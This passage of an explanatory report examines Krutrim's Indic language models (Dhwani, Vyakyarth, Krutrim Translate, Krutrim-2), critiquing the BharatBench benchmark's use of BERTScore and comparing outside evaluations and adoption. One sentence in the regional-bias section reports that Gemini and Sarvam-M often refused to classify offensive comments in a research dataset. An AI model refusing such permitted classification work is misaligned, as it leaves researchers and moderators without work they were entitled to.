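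Chitrarth's developers retrained all of Krutrim-1, but Dhwani's used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

W is one of the model's weight matrices, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. A matrix of 4,608 by 4,608 holds about 21 million numbers. Krutrim has not published its setting, but if B had eight columns and A had eight rows, for example, together they would hold about 74,000 numbers, or 0.35% as many. Training fewer numbers takes less memory and changes less of what the language model has already learned.

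Dhwani's training data came mainly from *IndicST*. Shah, Saxena and colleagues collected 10,800 hours of transcribed recordings from 14 open datasets and machine-translated the transcripts with IndicTrans2. They tried Vicuna and Llama 3.1 as the language model, but not Krutrim-1. Llama 3.1 did better, and most of its average scores rose slightly when they trained it on transcription before translation. Krutrim says it adapted Dhwani with techniques from this work and added translation data of its own.

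Krutrim measures Dhwani with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation. When translating from English, Dhwani averages 46.0, ranging from 39.0 for Malayalam to 57.7 for Hindi. When translating into English, its eight published scores average 29.1, though Krutrim reports the average as 30.0, and range from 17.4 for Telugu to 38.9 for Malayalam.

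Krutrim does not say which test produced these scores. It was probably IndicST's own test set, which comes from the same 14 datasets as the training data. Dhwani does worst when translating Telugu and Bengali into English, as does the best model of Shah and colleagues on that test set. On their other test sets, their model does worst with Kannada and Tamil.

If so, the scores partly measure how closely Dhwani imitates IndicTrans2, which generated the reference translations. Performance on other material could be much lower. Shah and colleagues' best model for translating English into Indic languages scored 26.5 on the familiar datasets, 16.0 on a separate collection of Indian-accented English, and 6.2 on synthetic speech with human-checked translations. An outside team, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), also combined Whisper with Krutrim's language model and averaged 28.88 when translating from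 English, though on a different test.

### Is the speech translator in Krutrim's report Dhwani?

*BharatBench* describes a speech translator with a Whisper encoder, an adapter and a Krutrim backbone, trained on 16,000 hours of synthetic data in nine languages. It may be a version of Dhwani, but Krutrim has not said so. The encoder, backbone and number of languages match, and IndicST plus Krutrim's own data could add up to 16,000 hours. However, the description mentions neither BEATs nor Dhwani, and the scores differ from Dhwani's both from and into English. For Hindi, the system scored 48, while Dhwani scored 57.7 from English and 35.7 into English.

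Krutrim compared this system with one that used models from Sarvam, a rival Indian AI company, and Llama 3.1. It also built two speech recognition systems, one with a Krutrim backbone and one with Sarvam's, and compared them with a commercial service it calls GCS, presumably Google Cloud Speech. Higher scores are better for translation, but the transcription figures are the percentage of words the system got wrong, so lower is better.

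| | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi | Gujarati | Tamil | Kannada | Telugu | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: Krutrim | 48 | 36 | 33 | 34 | 28 | 33 | 29 | 24 |
| Translation: Sarvam and Llama 3.1 | 49 | 36 | 34 | 36 | 33 | 37 | 34 | 29 |
| Transcription: Krutrim | 13 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 29 |
| Transcription: Sarvam | 14 | 17 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 27 | 27 |
| Transcription: GCS | 19 | 29 | 21 | 22 | 26 | 26 | 35 | 33 |

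In Krutrim's published comparison, the Krutrim backbone did not lead in any language in translation. It tied in Bengali and trailed by five points in Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. In transcription, the two backbones performed about equally, and both beat the commercial service in every language. Krutrim-1 seems to have been good enough at processing speech but weaker at producing the translation.

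### Vyakyarth and contrastive training

Vyakyarth computes a sentence's embedding by averaging the vectors of its tokens. To compare two sentences, a program computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is close to 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. In an example from Krutrim AI Labs, the Hindi for "I met my friend" has a cosine of 0.986 with the same sentence in English and 0.263 with "I love you". A search engine given the Hindi sentence would therefore return the correct translation, even though the two sentences share no letters.

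Krutrim credits this ability to contrastive training, which pulls matching sentences together and pushes others apart. The company does not name the loss it used, but the settings it lists (cosine similarity and a scale of 20) are the defaults of a common one:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{20\cos(a_i,\,b_i)}}{\sum_j e^{20\cos(a_i,\,b_j)}}$$

Here a_i is a sentence, b_i is its match, and the sum covers every candidate b_j in the same training batch, including the match. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right candidate. If the match has a cosine of 0.70 and the only other candidate has 0.60, the model gives the match a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. With the cosines from the Hindi example, the loss is practically zero. The other sentences in the batch serve as the wrong answers, so nobody has to label any.

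Krutrim tested Vyakyarth on cross-lingual retrieval, in which a model must find a sentence's translation in a pool of sentences. Vyakyarth averaged 98% across nine Indic languages, compared with 96% for Jina v3, a multilingual embedding model from the company Jina AI. Krutrim started from stsb-xlm-r-multilingual, which averaged 86%, and its training raised the score from 78% to 99% for Marathi and from 72% to 90% for Sanskrit.

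These scores show that Vyakyarth reliably matches short translated sentences, but they are too close to the maximum to be much use for ranking the best models. About a third of its lead over Jina v3 comes from Sanskrit (90.1% against 84.1%), while in Telugu the two are almost equal (97.5% against 97.3%). The task is also easier than real search, where a system has to match a short question to a passage that answers it, often among many passages on the same subject. In this test, the correct match has the same meaning as the original sentence, and most other sentences in the pool are about something else.

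Another limitation is that Vyakyarth processes at most 128 tokens and ignores the rest, so a developer would have to split longer documents into short passages first. Jina v3 accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Vyakyarth's short limit is odd because, according to *BharatBench*, the project set out to build an embedding model for large documents.

### Krutrim Translate

Krutrim Translate converts text between English and nine Indic languages. Krutrim AI Labs first trained a large model with 18 encoder layers, which read the source text, and 18 decoder layers, which write the translation. They improved it with back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating target-language text into the source language. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the large one. The smaller model, which is the one Krutrim released, has six encoder layers and three decoder layers. Removing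 decoder layers saves the most time because the decoder runs for every token of the translation, while the encoder runs only once.

Krutrim reports that the resulting model is at least four times as fast as IndicTrans2 "with minimal decline in performance". On IN22's general test, it averages 50.0 from English and 59.2 into English on chrF++, a measure of overlap in characters and words. Krutrim AI Labs' website also lists averages of 51.9 and 63.9, which are confusingly labelled but almost certainly belong to IndicTrans2. If so, the decline is arguably minimal from English, at about two points, but not into English, at nearly five.

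## Do BharatBench and outside tests bear out Krutrim's claims?

BharatBench and outside tests bear out Krutrim's claims only in part. Outside researchers found that Krutrim-2 handles Indic languages much better than Mistral NeMo, but no better overall than general-purpose models of similar size released within three months of it. BharatBench, Krutrim's own benchmark, makes Krutrim-2 look closer to the best systems than it is, because most of the benchmark's text tasks use a measure on which almost every model scores well.

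### What BharatBench contains

Krutrim argues on the model card that existing Indic benchmarks are translations of English ones and miss much of India's languages and culture. It presents BharatBench as a "natively Indic" alternative.

*BharatBench* describes five text tasks in eight Indic languages and English: questions about Indian culture, reading comprehension, translation, text classification and grammar correction. One culture question asks about the importance of Giddha, a Punjabi folk dance, and another about the traditional spices of Chettinad cooking in Tamil Nadu. People wrote all the reference answers to the culture questions, and Krutrim barred machine-written ones. The grammar task includes errors that English doesn't have, such as a verb form that is too familiar for a respectful pronoun. Krutrim also reports scores for two tasks it does not describe, multi-turn conversation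 and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text).

For the image part of BharatBench, Krutrim machine-translated four English tests, including the three on which it compared Chitrarth with Llama. The native material consists of 30 newspaper pictures per language, each with five questions from in-house language experts, and about 40 page images, mostly in Hindi, for testing text recognition.

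For the speech part, 50 native speakers recorded about 800 hours. Krutrim planned to have annotators rate 300 samples per language as good or bad, based on whether the meaning was preserved. That would be a useful test, but Krutrim published only automatic scores for speech. The recordings are proprietary, so nobody else can repeat the test without Krutrim's help.

Krutrim was wrong to describe all existing benchmarks as translations. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) introduced IndicQA, whose 18,579 questions in 11 Indic languages are based on Wikipedia articles about subjects such as Indian history, monuments, authors and festivals. Krutrim itself used IndicQA to test Krutrim-2.

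### Why almost every model scores well

Krutrim scored five of the seven text tasks with BERTScore, which compares a model's answer with a reference answer. A separate language model turns every token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{y_j \in y} \cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y} \max_{x_i \in x} \cos(x_i, y_j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

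Here x is the reference and y is the model's answer. R (recall) is high if everything in the reference has a close match in the answer, and P (precision) is high if everything in the answer has a close match in the reference. F combines the two and is the figure people usually report.

The measure's main advantage over counting shared words is that an answer can score well even if its wording differs from the reference. But it is a poor test of whether an answer is true. For example, the reference might be "Giddha is a folk dance of Punjab" and a model's answer "Giddha is a folk dance of Gujarat". If the first six words match perfectly and the two place names have a similarity of 0.8, the wrong answer scores 6.8/7, or 0.97.

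The same problem is extreme in grammar correction, because a model that returns "He go to the market" unchanged still matches nearly every word of the right answer.

Unrelated sentences also get BERTScores far above zero, because any two texts in the same language have something in common. BERTScore's developers offer a correction, (F − b)/(1 − b), where F is the raw score and b is the average score for unrelated sentences. If b were 0.80, for example, scores of 0.85 and 0.90 would become 0.25 and 0.50. Krutrim's figures are probably uncorrected, since they are so high and close together.

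On the culture questions, every model scores between 0.80 and 0.91 in every language. Averaged over the nine languages, GPT-4o scores 0.89 and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scores 0.86. On text classification, which Krutrim scored by accuracy, GPT-4o averages 0.83 and Llama 3.2 3B averages 0.55.

The IndicCOPA results show how misleading BERTScore can be. Each question in this test describes a situation and offers two possible causes or effects, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. Kallappa and colleagues reported BERTScores of 0.83 to 0.89 for Krutrim-1, but Krutrim later reported its accuracy as 0.51. The two options describe the same scene, so even the wrong one resembles the right one and can get a high BERTScore. Krutrim-2's accuracy is 0.80, well above Krutrim-1's and Mistral NeMo's (0.58) but below GPT-4o's (0.91).

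### Krutrim-2's results

The model card gives these averages across languages:

| Task | Measure | Mistral NeMo Instruct | Krutrim-2 | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian culture | BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Grammar correction | BERTScore | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Conversation | BERTScore | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
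| Comprehension | BERTScore | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Text classification | Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Named entities | Accuracy | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Krutrim claims that Krutrim-2 places in the top three on five of the seven tasks "among much larger open source and commercial models". This is true, but those five are exactly the tasks scored by BERTScore, and Krutrim-2 comes fourth on the other two. Its only competitors in the table were Mistral NeMo, Krutrim-1 and three larger models, so after beating the first two it needed to match only one larger model to reach the top three.

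*BharatBench* also describes Krutrim-2 as the best model on Indian culture in most languages. Krutrim-2 ties for first in five of nine languages, while GPT-4o is first or tied for first in six. Krutrim-2's English score on this task is the lowest of the ten models. In grammar correction, most of its small lead over GPT-4o comes from Marathi, where GPT-4o and the 3B Llama model both score exactly 0.87. A tie between two such different models suggests a problem with the Marathi questions or their reference answers.

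Krutrim's blog post *Introducing BharatBench* lists as a key finding that models trained for Indian languages "tend to perform much better than generic models". The post's accuracy figures contradict this. GPT-4o beats Krutrim-2 in all nine languages on both the classification and named-entity tasks.

Krutrim has one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on BERTScore. People rated several models' answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them, and Krutrim-2 scored highest for Indian cultural context. Blind ratings are a better way to judge such answers, so this result deserves more weight than the 0.88 in the table, though Krutrim ran this test too.

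### An unexplained score and small samples

Mistral NeMo's score of 0.56 for Indian culture is almost certainly wrong, because its nine scores in *BharatBench* range from 0.80 to 0.89 and average 0.84. Using that average instead of 0.56 reduces Krutrim's apparent improvement on the model from 0.32 to 0.04, and the measure provides little evidence either way.

The two documents also disagree on text classification. The model card describes the test as 5-shot, *BharatBench* describes it as zero-shot, and their scores differ. The zero-shot scores average 0.73 for Krutrim-2 and 0.72 for Mistral NeMo, a lead of about one point compared with five on the card. GPT-4o is still ten points ahead.

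The test sets are probably small. Each of the 90 classification scores in *BharatBench* (ten models in nine languages) equals a whole number divided by 60, rounded to two decimals. About 40% of two-decimal scores, such as 0.71 and 0.84, can't be produced this way, and none of them appears. This suggests that the classification task has 60 questions per language, which would also fit Krutrim's description of a dataset of "300 examples" over five tasks, if that means 300 for each language.

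With 60 questions and an accuracy of about 0.7, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{60}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points either way. Krutrim-2 trails Mistral NeMo by five points in Hindi and leads it by five in Gujarati, and each of those gaps would be just three questions. Averages over all nine languages are steadier, with a margin of about four points, so GPT-4o's lead in classification is real. Krutrim acknowledges that BharatBench is in a "nascent stage" and plans to add languages, prompts and tasks.

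### Outside tests of Krutrim-2

The broadest outside test, *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025), measures hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false answers. The researchers put 10,265 questions to 12 models and also ran two of the models in compressed form. The questions covered facts, mathematics, reasoning and language skills in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. The researchers gave the instructions first in English, then in the question's language. Their main score runs from 0 to 1.

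| Model | Score, English instructions | Score, native instructions | Wrong language, English instructions | Wrong language, native instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 29% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.42 | 0.35 | 29% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.31 | 0.27 | 22% | 18% |
| Krutrim-2 12B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 28% | 18% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.19 | 0.11 | 36% | 42% |

Krutrim-2 came sixth of the 12 with English instructions and fifth with native-language ones. It scored far above Mistral NeMo, which is good evidence that Krutrim's training worked. Its score also didn't drop when the instructions changed language, while the other four models in the table did worse. But it only matched Google's Gemma 3 of the same size and scored well below Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.

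Mathematics accounts for at least a third of Qwen3's lead. Qwen3 scored 0.83 on the mathematics questions, while Krutrim-2 was among the models that scored below 0.3. That is surprising because Krutrim-2 scored 0.71 on GSM8K in Krutrim's own tests, although the questions here included harder subjects such as precalculus.

Krutrim-2 did worse than Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on general facts but slightly better than both on facts about India, which supports Krutrim's claim about cultural knowledge. Its results were fairly even across languages, with Odia and Marathi only a little behind Hindi and Gujarati. The tokenizer's inefficiency in Odia therefore seems to affect users' costs and available context more than accuracy.

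Terdalkar and colleagues translated most of the questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and people checked about 10% of them. Translation errors probably lowered every model's scores but would not obviously favour one model. The compressed 4-bit version of Krutrim-2 did as well as the full one, which helps people with modest hardware.

Krutrim-2 did better in a test of recognising prejudice against people from particular parts of India. For *IndRegBias*, Panda, Anil and Shukla (2026) collected 25,000 Reddit and YouTube comments, many of them mixing English with an Indic language. Students labelled each comment as biased or not. When given no examples, Krutrim-2 agreed with the labels 73% of the time, one point behind two Qwen3 models and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (69%), Sarvam-M (57%) and Mistral NeMo (53%).

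Most of these gaps should be interpreted cautiously. In the dataset, 52% of comments are biased, so a model that called everything biased would have an accuracy of 0.52 and an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.68. Mistral NeMo scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.69. Panda and colleagues at one point call it "Mistral-Nemo-Base", so they may have compared Krutrim's instruct model with a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Gemini and Sarvam-M lost marks because they often refused to classify offensive comments. Mistral 7B, an older model with no special Indic training, scored 70%.

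In a second task, the models graded biased comments as mild, moderate or severe. Krutrim-2 scored slightly higher than Mistral NeMo on mild comments (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.58), but lower on moderate ones (0.55 against 0.59) and severe ones (0.32 against 0.35).

A model that knows a language better does not necessarily judge harm in it better. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, asked four American and four Indian models, including one from Krutrim, to rate how harmful comments about disabled people were. The American models overestimated the harm and the Indian ones underestimated it. All eight rated the comments as less harmful in Hindi. Local training may therefore not make an Indian model more sensitive to local abuse, which matters if it is used for content moderation.

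### An outside speech translator built on Krutrim-1

Wei, Wu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen chose Krutrim-1 and Dhwani's design for their entry in a 2025 speech translation competition. They trained a separate system for each direction between English and Hindi, Bengali or Tamil, using only the organisers' data (*HITSZ's End-To-End Speech Translation Systems*, 2025).

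| Language | From English (BLEU) | Into English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 33.8 | 39.3 |
| Bengali | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| Tamil | 22.8 | 19.3 |

The scores from English average 27.9, so the 28.88 that the team gives is probably a slip. Scores into English average the same.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in how Krutrim-1 follows instructions. The team tried training it to transcribe the Indic speech before translating it into English, but only about two-thirds of its responses followed the required format. For those responses, the BLEU score for Tamil rose from 20.9 to 34.8. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because the lower figure covers all the recordings and the higher one covers only those the model handled properly, which may have been easier. Wei and colleagues concluded that the model needs to follow instructions better before this method can work. They also want it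 to write Indic languages better, to improve translation from English.

### Adoption and what followed

In April 2025, two months after the release, Hugging Face listed 364 downloads of Krutrim-2 for the previous month, very few for a model Krutrim had presented as a foundation for Indian developers. The licence may have discouraged companies, but it allows research, and some academics used the models in the studies above.

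Krutrim used its own models to help build *BhashaKritika*, a collection of 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in ten languages. It relied on human ratings to decide which models to use for each language, often choosing more than one. It chose Krutrim-2 for seven languages, Gemma 3 for six and Llama-3.3-70B for three, but did not choose Krutrim-2 for Bengali or Odia. Krutrim also used Vyakyarth to group the finished texts by subject and find missing Indian topics.

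To translate 30 million English documents, the team compared several systems and chose one from its rival Sarvam rather than relying on its own work. Krutrim has published part of the resulting dataset, which may be more useful to other developers than another model.

Sarvam also took over much of the attention that Krutrim had sought. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, a 24B model built on Mistral Small, using the same approach as Krutrim-2 with a base twice the size. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which did not test Krutrim-2, ranked Sarvam-M first of five models, with an average of 74.4% against 72.1% for Gemma 2 27B. That lead means little, because most of the scores are multiples of 10 or 20%, which suggests only five or ten questions per task.

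The gap between Krutrim and Sarvam has since become much clearer. Sarvam trained its next models from scratch with government-funded computing and reports an MMLU score of 90.6 out of 100 for the largest, compared with 63 for Krutrim-2. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Krutrim is not one of the 12 developers that India's national AI programme supports. Investors have also favoured Sarvam, which raised $346 million of the $399 million that went to Indic AI startups in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026).

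BharatBench has not become a common standard either. The same survey of Indian models, by Avinash Agarwal and Vridhi Jain of India's national identity authority, lists BharatBench results only for Krutrim-2. Agarwal and Jain gave Indic-language testing zero out of two for independent verification, which is slightly harsh because the hallucination and regional bias studies both tested Krutrim-2 independently. They also class Krutrim-2 as "India-led" rather than as an adaptation of a foreign model. If it did start from Mistral NeMo's weights, it is an adaptation under their definitions.

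Krutrim may have stopped developing the models. On the model card, it promised continuous improvement through further training, but Agarwal and Jain were still using Krutrim-2 to represent the company in August 2026, 18 months after its release. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, a comparison from October 2026, names a model from the Indian company Gnani but none from Krutrim. The company, now focused on cloud services, reported its first annual profit, for the financial year ending in March 2026, according to Rediff.
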